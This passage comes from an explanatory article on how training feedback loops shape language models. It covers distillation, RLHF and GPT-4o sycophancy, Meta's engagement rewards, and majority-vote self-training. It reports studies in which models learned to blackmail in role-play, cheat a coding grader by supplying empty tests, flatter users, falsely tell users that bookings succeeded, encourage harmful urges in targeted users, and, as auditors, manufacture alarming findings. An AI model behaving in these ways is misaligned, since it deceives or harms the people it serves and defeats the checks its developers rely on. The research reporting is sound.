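| Certain prompts cause the trait whatever the answers | Against, for the same reason |
| Pretraining fixes the trait whatever SFT follows | Against, since other teachers' answers removed it |

Negative emotion followed a different pattern. It fell when the prompts changed and depended much less on the teacher.

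The team then looked for the examples responsible. About 7% of the prompts had answers that mentioned a date, and about 5% had answers that involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to the date prompts with Olmo's removed the date confusion, and doing the same for the role-play prompts removed the blackmail. Deleting those prompts instead had almost no effect. After a deletion, the model seems to learn the same behavior from the teacher's other answers, whereas a replacement gives it something different to learn.

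In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) found the same contrast with open models. Training NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super on answers from Gemma 4 raised its blackmail rate from 4.7% to 25.8%. The rate was 26.2% when the role-play prompts were deleted from the training data, and 8.7% when the prompts were kept but Gemma's answers to them were replaced with those of a model that rarely blackmailed. But a smaller student model trained on Gemma's answers hardly blackmailed at all.

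These traits are broader than a favourite word, but Rosser and Lee found that stock phrases and formatting can also survive filtering of the training data. They fine-tuned an Olmo 3 model on a small sample of its SFT data. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible for it did not make the model use such wording less often. Stripping all the bold type from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold type either. Filtering did work for refusals and in a test where half the data was bad financial advice. In that test, a judge model removed nearly all the bad examples, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 18.7% to zero.

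If goblins came only from examples that contained them, OpenAI's filter should work as it did for the financial advice. If they are part of a broader playful style, the remaining answers could bring them back or encourage another whimsical word. It would then be safer to have a model without the habit rewrite the playful answers than to delete them. Subliminal learning is also harder to rule out for OpenAI than for Google DeepMind. Anthropic describes a model that learned to prefer owls from number sequences written by a teacher model that preferred owls. This happened only when the two shared a base model. OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5 has the same base model as the models that wrote its SFT examples.

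### "Delve" and other overused words

Other words had spread in this way before "goblin". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and Instruct versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the Instruct model's. Of 32 words that earlier studies had listed as overused by language models, including "delve", 28 were more common in the Instruct model's text. The Instruct model had gone through both SFT and DPO, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preference training.

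Juzek and Ward therefore asked people to choose between pairs of abstracts with similar content, one of which contained many more of the suspect words. Participants preferred the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time. In the reward-model formula, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1 points. At β = 0.05, this gap is enough to multiply the odds of the style that uses more of these words by nearly seven.

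But the preference may be due to chance. The main test treats 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20. A second analysis allows for differences between participants, but it tests whether the preference differs from zero when it should test against 50%. The estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors from 50%. Their earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), had found a slight preference for abstracts without such words, possibly because people had become wary of "delve".

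Evidence on whole constructions is also mixed. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes the overuse of "not X but Y" in English to RLHF, but acknowledges that this is an inference. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted the Mandarin equivalent and found 2.4 to 8.7 uses per 10,000 characters in commercial models, compared with 0.9 in human writing. Ten of twelve open checkpoints, which included SFT and DPO versions, had rates below 0.5, so those stages do not always cause overuse.

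Outside researchers have to infer from the finished model what a company's reward favoured. OpenAI could compare the reward scores directly, so its audit is better evidence of a cause than anything published about "delve".

### How general is the danger?

On one reading, the goblins are an early sign of a serious alignment problem. OpenAI designed a reward for a minor product feature, and the reward apparently changed the model's behaviour elsewhere. The company saw the first signs in November but found the cause only after the next model had started training. A harmful habit could arise in the same way and be harder to detect, because a slight increase in overconfidence, for example, would not show up in a search for a single word as the goblins do.

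One argument for drawing a smaller lesson is that the reward scored creature metaphors highly and training produced more of them, with no sign of a hidden goal. The habit also didn't appear in every context. Just before OpenAI published its account, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* asked the models short questions, ten times each. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. The post took the lack of goblins as evidence against RLHF as the cause. That was a mistake, because a model can overuse goblins as metaphors without naming them when asked for an animal.

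The goblins alone support only the smaller lesson, that developers should check what a reward does outside the prompts where they apply it. A reinforcement-learning experiment by Zhao and colleagues is better evidence for the wider danger. They trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a flawed grader, which gave full marks to any program that supplied its own empty test. After training, the model cheated in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt, 41.8% without a system prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating.

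Their penalty on answers without a system prompt cut cheating to 0.2% or less under every prompt tested. Accuracy under the training prompt still rose from 38.0% to 44.2%, nearly as much as in the run that cheated. An ordinary KL penalty of the same weight also stopped the cheating, but accuracy reached only 40.7%.

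## Training on people's approval, from GPT-2 to GPT-4o

The grader that taught Qwen3-4B to cheat on coding problems was a fixed program. When people provide the reward, they often keep making new judgements as the model changes, and those judgements can make a fault worse.

### A reversed sign in 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early case at OpenAI. Researchers were training a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue book passages in a positive, happy tone. They used RLHF with a KL penalty, and labellers picked the best of four continuations. The researchers instructed labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful.

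A change to the code then accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, which set up a loop:

1. The policy wrote an occasional explicit continuation.
2. Labellers rejected it, so the reward model gave such text a very low score.
3. The bug turned the low score into a high reward.
4. The policy wrote more explicit text, which went back to the labellers.

The labellers' diligence made this worse. The reward model learns about explicit text from a choice among four continuations only if some of them are explicit and some aren't. About 4% of choices include such a mix when 1% of continuations are explicit, and 88% do when half are. So as explicit text became more common, labellers supplied more evidence against it, and the bug caused that evidence to push the model towards explicit text. The model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out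 only when training had finished.

The text stayed fluent because of a second error. The policy was supposed to maximise r − β · log (π/π_ref). Reversing the sign of that whole expression would also reward the policy for moving away from natural text, which usually produces gibberish. But the same bug reversed the sign of the KL penalty too. The most natural reading is that the two reversals cancelled out for the penalty, leaving

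−r(x, y) − β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The optimum is then π_ref · exp(−r/β), so training pushed the policy toward the lowest-scoring text that GPT-2 might plausibly write. In the ordinary runs on positive tone, the team aimed for a KL divergence of 10 nats. A divergence that large allows a policy to write only one kind of text, which the reference model produces once in 22,000 attempts, and to word it as naturally as the reference model would.

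Ziegler and colleagues suggest copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the assembly line. An automatic stop might have worked too. When their system collected labels during training, labellers also compared the current policy's text with the original model's, and a policy trained to write what labellers reject should lose nearly all of those comparisons.

Training on approval also had odd effects when the reward's sign was correct. In the same project, GPT-2 learned to summarise from 60,000 human labels, and it copied whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. The labelling instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Copying is also quick to check, so some labellers may have relied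 on it as a shortcut when judging summaries. The original model copied occasionally, and training reinforced this until the model mostly copied.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

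In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. On 2 May, it explained more fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

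Changes that look harmless separately can together favor flattery. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a candid one, and the thumbs reward scores it 0.5 points above. If the thumbs reward makes up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores 0.14 points higher overall. Two changes each raise that share by ten percentage points. With either change alone, the candid answer still leads by 0.06 points, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.02.

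A model can become sycophantic even if raters favor flattery only slightly, because training can amplify a small preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formalizes this problem as a change in how often a policy endorses a false belief that the user has revealed.

OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before the release. Its offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users and compares their reactions. The company judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to earn, so the A/B test was not an independent check.

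Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style, but OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the update, known internally as HH, had won the A/B tests because users came back more often. It also reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that HH was too sycophantic. If that is right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

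OpenAI then changed its release rules. Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. The company said it was adding tests for sycophancy, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and planning early trials of some updates with volunteers. It also promised to announce subtle updates and list their known limitations.

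The thumbs data are a plausible main cause of the sycophancy, but this remains uncertain because OpenAI published no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs reward. It also gave no figures for the reward weights or for how often either version was sycophantic. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

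The accounts also don't describe a feedback loop that repeated. The faulty version was fully available for only about three days, and OpenAI doesn't report training on people's reactions to it. A loop would have formed if the company had kept this version and rewarded the next one for whatever had earned thumbs-up. Release decisions can have a similar effect, since a company that keeps only the versions users return to selects for users' approval even without a reward model that measures it.

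Users can also disapprove when a developer makes a model less sycophantic. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI cut sycophantic answers from 14.5% to under 6% with GPT-5, and that many users found the accompanying changes jarring.

### Simulated users who can be manipulated

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed in simulation that the effects of training on approval could get much worse. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model on both groups using KTO, a relative of DPO that doesn't need paired answers,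 and started the next round with the updated model.

| Setting | What the user brings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | An urge to drink, gamble, steal or do something else harmful | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | A request for a booking, which always fails because of an error the user can't see | Say that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | Doubts about trying something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks, so that the user is more likely to try it |
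| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's politics | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned it too.

In these experiments, every user rewarded the behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. In a further test, only 2% of users gave high ratings when the model encouraged their harmful urges. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else proper advice.

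Such a small group can be enough because the model can treat users differently. Suppose a harmful reply gains three points from a manipulable user and loses three from anyone else. Giving it to everyone lowers the average rating by 2.88 points, but giving it only to the manipulable 2% raises the average by 0.06. Training therefore rewards the model for using any clue that separates the two groups. Keeping only the highest-rated conversations also gives satisfied users extra influence. If all conversations are ranked in a single list and only the top 6.25% are kept, 2% of users can supply almost a third of the positive examples.

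In the main experiment the clue was fairly obvious, because the profiles of manipulable users described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues therefore tried less obvious clues, with equal numbers of both kinds of user. When the only difference was that manipulable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned even faster. When the profiles and opening messages were identical, it had to rely on what users revealed during the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with manipulable users and 20% of those with others.

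Adding standard safety examples to the training data helped little in therapy conversations, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. The examples improved the model's scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was.

The team also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model began steering users away from booking at all. The filter often missed this, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deception. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed the blatant cases, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

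Public benchmarks were little help in finding the problem. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often barely moved, even when every simulated user in training was manipulable. When 2% of users were manipulable, the scores matched the original model's. General tests rarely contain the clues that trigger the behaviour, so developers need to examine conversations like those used in training. Asking the model to reason before answering didn't help either, because in its written reasoning it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

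The experiments are limited because they involved no real people, and having one model rate another adds its own problems. In the action-advice setting, users who did the harmful thing always had a good experience, which made their later ratings more generous. Although 2% was enough in this simulation, that figure isn't an estimate of how many real users are manipulable. Paid raters should be harder to target because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer.

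### Heart reactions and repeated goodbyes

Two later studies at Meta involved real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart, which happens to about one message in a thousand. They combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety, and tested three weights for the heart reward, each on at least a million user prompts.

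| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The model therefore learned to say goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the model trained with the highest weight said goodbye each time. Han and colleagues write in the introduction that training on hearts maintained helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop. They recommend the lower weight as a compromise and suggest that a future version reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

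*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer process, in which Meta developed 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta used conversations with each version as training material for the next. Prompts from the latest version's conversations raised engagement depth, a measure of use, by 10.6% compared with prompts from older versions, which gives Meta a commercial reason to keep training on recent conversations.

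The reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but in only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing. In the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and now aims to keep the share of comparisons a new version wins below 65%.

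Versions 11 and 12 also used far more emojis than earlier ones. Engagement metrics alone would not have exposed this, since version 11 had raised engagement depth by 18.2%. In a separate experiment that hid emojis from the reward model, the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the conversation history, because a model tends to copy the style of its earlier messages. They now clean the training prompts too. A program that removed overused phrases such as "OMG" from prompts and SFT examples cut repetitive phrases in live conversations by 60%.

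They also decided against using predicted thumbs-up directly as a reinforcement-learning reward. Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so flattering replies get higher predicted ratings. Users also tend to rate the final answer rather than the clarifying questions before it, so long answers get higher predicted ratings than questions. The team uses these predictions only to help choose examples for supervised training.

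Faults such as the emoji habit faded within a few versions, after staff noticed them and changed the data or the labelling instructions. The paper describes the whole process as self-correcting because these faults faded, but the cycle had no way to correct them without staff. The main measure of success was how much people used the product, which may differ from how much they benefited.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) warns that when a company repeatedly retrains a model on feedback, a malicious user can plant false knowledge that later reaches everyone else.

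### When the users change too

All of these loops can form without people changing. The labellers in 2019 could reject explicit text by the same standard all night, and Meta's users could keep giving hearts to farewell messages. A different kind of loop forms if people adopt ideas from a model and then pass them on to its successor through their messages and ratings. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop reduces the variety of people's beliefs and can entrench false ones.

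Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person makes their own noisy measurements and also takes account of the AI's estimate, with a degree of trust λ₂. The AI bases its estimate on everyone's current beliefs, with a degree of trust λ₁. People treat the AI as an independent source, although its estimate already contains their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. Each round trip multiplies this borrowed confidence by

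(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂

If the result is below 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the borrowed confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so early errors become permanent. At 1.1, fifty round trips multiply the confidence by 117. With 100 people, a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to push the result above 1.

The threshold looks easy to cross in a large population only if trust doesn't shrink as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually give each opinion less weight in a larger group. An AI that averaged everyone's beliefs would have a λ₁ of 1/(N − 1). The formula then reduces to λ₂, and lock-in occurs only if people trust the AI more than themselves.

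They also ran simulations in which GPT-4.1 nano played 100 people with opinions on a contested topic, such as whether population decline is good for the young. The same model played an authority that summarised these opinions and reported them back to the group. On all four topics tested, opinions converged near one end of the scale. Since one model played every part and received no new evidence, the result may reflect how GPT-4.1 nano responds to authority more than how people do.

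The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations that about 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted ideas about morality, politics or religion from users' messages and measured how varied those ideas were. If models narrow people's ideas, variety should start to fall faster when a version trained on newer data replaces an older one. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they could test.

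Other results were mixed. Over the whole year, the variety of these ideas fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the team followed the most active users individually, all six measures suggested that version changes reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

The study can't show why variety fell after the version changes. A new version may be better at certain tasks and so change what people use it for. The messages show which subjects people raised, but someone who asks about fewer political subjects hasn't necessarily changed their opinions. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and argue that AI companies are best placed to improve on it, because they could randomly assign their users to different versions and follow them for longer.

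## Models trained on their own verdicts

People's ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and a checking program usually needs the right answer. Some developers therefore let a model supply the reward. The simplest method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), needs only a list of questions. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a policy answer each question 64 times and took the most common final answer as the label. They then trained the policy on 32 of those answers, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matched the label and 0 for the others. The training questions came from the test, without their answers. On the 2024 AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

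### How a vote settles one problem

Suppose a policy answers a problem with A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. In a vote of 64 answers, A wins about 97% of the time. If each round of training reaches the KL-regularised optimum and the new policy becomes the next reference model, then each round multiplies the odds of A against the rest by e^(1/β). At β = 1, the shares change as follows:

| Rounds | A | B | C |
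|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 16.1% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 7.2% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

This calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so accuracy on the problem rises from 50% to 100% if A is correct and falls from 30% to zero if B is correct.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, state this as a theorem that assumes the most common answer never changes and every update raises its share. These assumptions aren't enough, because the share could rise at every step and still level off at 80%. The updates also have to keep covering a reasonable fraction of the remaining distance to the optimum. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for ordinary gradient ascent.

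*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) points out that TTRL raised the share of MATH-500 problems on which Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most common answer was right from 66.4% to 85.2%. If each problem had developed separately, accuracy on the whole test would have ended at the initial 66.4%.

### What wrong labels can teach

Zuo and colleagues found that a wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards. On the AIME problems, only 37% of the first labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose two of ten answers agree on a wrong number and the other eight are wrong too, but all different. Those eight correctly get no reward, so 80% of the rewards are right. But in the example with A, B and C, if B is correct, only the C answers get the correct reward, so 20% of the rewards are right.

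Reward accuracy, however, overstates the quality of the training signal. In the group of ten, both positive rewards go to the same wrong answer, and GRPO gives each of those two responses an advantage of +2, against −0.5 for each of the others. On its own, this problem trains the model toward the wrong answer, so the improvement has to come from other problems.

Wilson and colleagues measured how this happens. All problems in a batch update the same parameters, and each problem contributes less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. The team estimates that the update still raised the chance of a correct answer on 82% of them. The team also kept the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems out of training. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of these. After 20 steps,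 the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce.

Wrong labels do little damage when their effects point in unrelated directions. If each true reward r, which is 0 or 1, flips with probability ε, its average becomes ε + (1 − 2ε) · r. The baseline removes the constant, so flipping 30% of the rewards at random shrinks the expected update to 40% of its size without changing its direction. Errors that follow a shared rule are far more harmful. Wilson and colleagues flipped 20% of the rewards by marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct. The cosine between the resulting update and the true one, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell to 0.29, and it was negative when 31% were flipped.

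Majority-vote errors behaved like random ones in these measurements, but training on true labels still improved accuracy more. After 20 steps, the vote's accuracy on all of MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with true ones. The errors also accumulated slightly faster from step to step than unrelated errors would, and the run was short. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a formal account of when such labels can be trusted.

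### One answer to every question

Longer training can collapse when the model's errors agree. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes from 32 answers per problem. With two of their three training sets, the best accuracy on unseen competition problems matched that of training with true labels. With the hardest set, DAPO's 17,398 problems, accuracy rose just as fast at first. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy eventually reached with true labels, then collapsed as the reward jumped. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

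A policy that gives the same answer to every question earns a perfect score, since all its answers to any question agree. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't Peek at the Answer* how training produces such a policy. An update that makes the final answer "1" more likely on one problem also makes it slightly more likely on others, where it then wins more votes. In their run with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, nearly every answer eventually became 1. The average reward rose from 1.35 to almost 2, the maximum, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose correct answer is 1.

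Rewarding a model's confidence leads to other shortcuts. He et al. compared majority voting with four confidence rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One reward was the probability of the whole response. If each token has a probability of 99%, a 50-token response scores 0.61 and a 200-token response scores 0.13, so the policy learned to write very short responses. Two rewards for low entropy produced repetitive text. Models trained with majority voting or self-certainty, a reward that measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform, declined more slowly. The team then combined the settings that had kept training most stable, but training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

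He and colleagues found an exception for small training sets. In 600-step runs with majority voting, they saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the policy learned to exploit the reward. Shafayat and colleagues suggest a reason. With only 30 AIME problems, the model's answers to each soon agree and learning stops. A large set keeps supplying problems on which its answers still differ, so the model can always gain more reward by giving the same answer to every problem.

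### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the rewards are random, so the early gains do not prove that votes identify correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards, reports that accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME problems.

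One explanation is that clipping, which can favour some tokens even when rewards don't, amplified Qwen's existing tendency to reason in code. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with spurious rewards makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. On a benchmark the model had not seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

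A third view is that stronger models benefit more, whatever their family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes entropy. Its training problems come from sources that are not on Qwen2.5-Math's published list, but clean training data does not rule out memorized answers to the test problems.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* gives the best evidence that the effect is not peculiar to Qwen. Its prompts contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens in place of the problem. A version of OLMo-2 trained on these prompts with coin-toss rewards improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. No answer to a random string can be correct, so training must have brought out an ability the model already had. The results were very different when the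 prompts also lacked the instruction.

The choice of model therefore matters for claims about self-training. Shafayat and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-7B throughout, the same model that improved so much with random rewards. The evidence for TTRL is broader, since it also raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 48.6% to 63.7%. A control run with random rewards on the same model would show how much of the gain comes from the votes.

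### Keeping the vote from taking over

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues kept correct answers for 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems, and used them to find the step at which accuracy peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so this small labelled set was enough to decide when to stop.

Their second remedy keeps the labels fixed. The base model votes once on every problem before training, and the policy trains against the stored answers. If the stored answer is 24, a policy that answers 1 gets no reward, however well its samples agree. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as with fresh votes. However, the policy's later improvement can't correct a wrong label. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen base model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but delivered much less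 of the true update. Fixed labels may therefore make training more stable but reduce how much the policy learns.

A third remedy is to train on easier problems, where the vote is more often right. Shafayat and colleagues kept the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either by the base model's accuracy or, without labels, by the size of its majority. Neither version collapsed in three passes through the data, and both reached accuracy comparable to training on all of DAPO with true labels. Selecting by majority size would drop the problem with the 50/30/20 split if most other problems had larger majorities, but it would keep a problem where nearly all of the model's answers are the same wrong one.

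Ye and colleagues instead exclude the final answer's tokens from the update. The vote still determines the reward, but training can raise the reward only by changing the reasoning. They also set each answer's reward to its share of the group's answers. In the 50/30/20 example, the rewards are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which average 0.38 across the group, so A still gains at the expense of B and C. Finally, the model compares pairs of its own solutions and gives a short answer for each pair, which adds votes with little extra computation.

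On nine tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3% with this method and 43.9% with true labels. Majority voting averaged 41.4% even at its best checkpoint. The collapse returned without the mask. Giving the answer tokens a quarter of the normal update was safe, but accuracy gradually declined at half and soon collapsed at three quarters. The larger Qwen3-14B-Base also needed the mask. Under majority voting, it rose from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%, while the masked version finished at 80.3%.

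Two theorems support the method. According to the first, majority voting draws the policy toward a single shared answer. This theorem treats the final answer as one choice from a list, gives each choice a score component shared across problems, and assumes that the KL penalty is too weak to dominate. According to the second, masking prevents the collapse. This theorem assumes that a policy can force agreement only by departing from the reference model throughout its reasoning, which makes the KL penalty grow with the length of the text.

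That last assumption is doubtful. A policy could reason normally for 500 tokens and then write "so the answer is 1" just before the masked part. This would change only a few tokens, so the penalty would stay small. It did not happen in the experiments, where the masked policy kept giving varied answers, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

### Auditors that manufactured findings

Many tasks have no final answer to vote on, so developers use another model as the judge. A fixed judge can't pick up mistakes from the policy, but the policy can learn to exploit the judge's errors. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with three fixed process reward models (step-by-step graders). All three runs collapsed within 40 steps. Accuracy fell from about 53% to zero in two runs and to 2.2% in the third. Stored labels are safer than a fixed grader because only one answer matches a label, whereas a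 grader may give high scores to many kinds of bad reasoning.

Anthropic met a similar problem when it trained alignment auditors, models that probe another model for unwanted behaviour. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 for this job and first scored each investigation separately. The reward measured how concerning the findings were when the target was a production model, and was yes-or-no when the target had a hidden behaviour planted in its system prompt.

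The auditor exploited both rewards by learning to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Under the first reward it often pressed its targets into confessing, and under the second it became aggressive and manipulative. Both rewards favoured an impression over the quality the developers wanted, as users did when they rewarded flattery.

Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario, so neither report could gain from having a worse-behaved target. The judge might still prefer the more dramatic report, and if every target hides something, an auditor risks little by alleging a fault. The team therefore added harmless targets, which proved necessary to keep false alarms rare. In the best version, harmless targets made up half of each batch.

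| Measure (higher is better) | Trained Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit quality | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| Realism of the investigation | 14.0 | 13.1 |

The trained auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Its realism score rose from 4.6, although no reward targeted realism directly. Its skill also carried over to harder targets whose hidden behaviour came from fine-tuning.

As the best auditor improved, it narrowed its methods and settled on controlled experiments, in which it varied the framing of a question and compared the target's replies. This approach is sensible, but an auditor with only one method may miss faults that another method would find. Training against several families of target models kept the methods more varied.

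### When the judge changes too

A judge that learns along with the policy can correct its early mistakes, but the policy can also lead it into new ones, as happens with majority votes. One compromise is a teacher that follows the policy slowly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes Co-Rewarding, which uses such a teacher and also checks agreement across related questions. If the teacher's weights move 1% of the way towards the policy's at each step, the teacher takes 69 steps to absorb half of a sudden change. The slow update filters out brief errors but only delays lasting ones. Another safeguard, TTRL-Guard, intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. The survey notes that rewards of this kind still depend on the model's own answers.

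A changing judge can work when checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues had Qwen3 models judge their own solutions to Countdown puzzles, where checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. Around step 200 the judgements became less accurate as the policy exploited them, but their accuracy then recovered, and true performance kept rising. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. The instruction-tuned version succeeded with both and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

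*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does part of the checking outside the model, using a tool to verify answers before they earn a reward. If the tool shows that A is wrong in the 50/30/20 example, B can win with 30% of the votes.

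## Agents and reasoning text that fall into repetition

A policy can repeat itself across problems, for example by answering 1 to every question. It can also repeat itself within a single response, or within an episode where it acts as an agent and takes several turns to search, shop or play a game before it receives a reward.

### The echo trap

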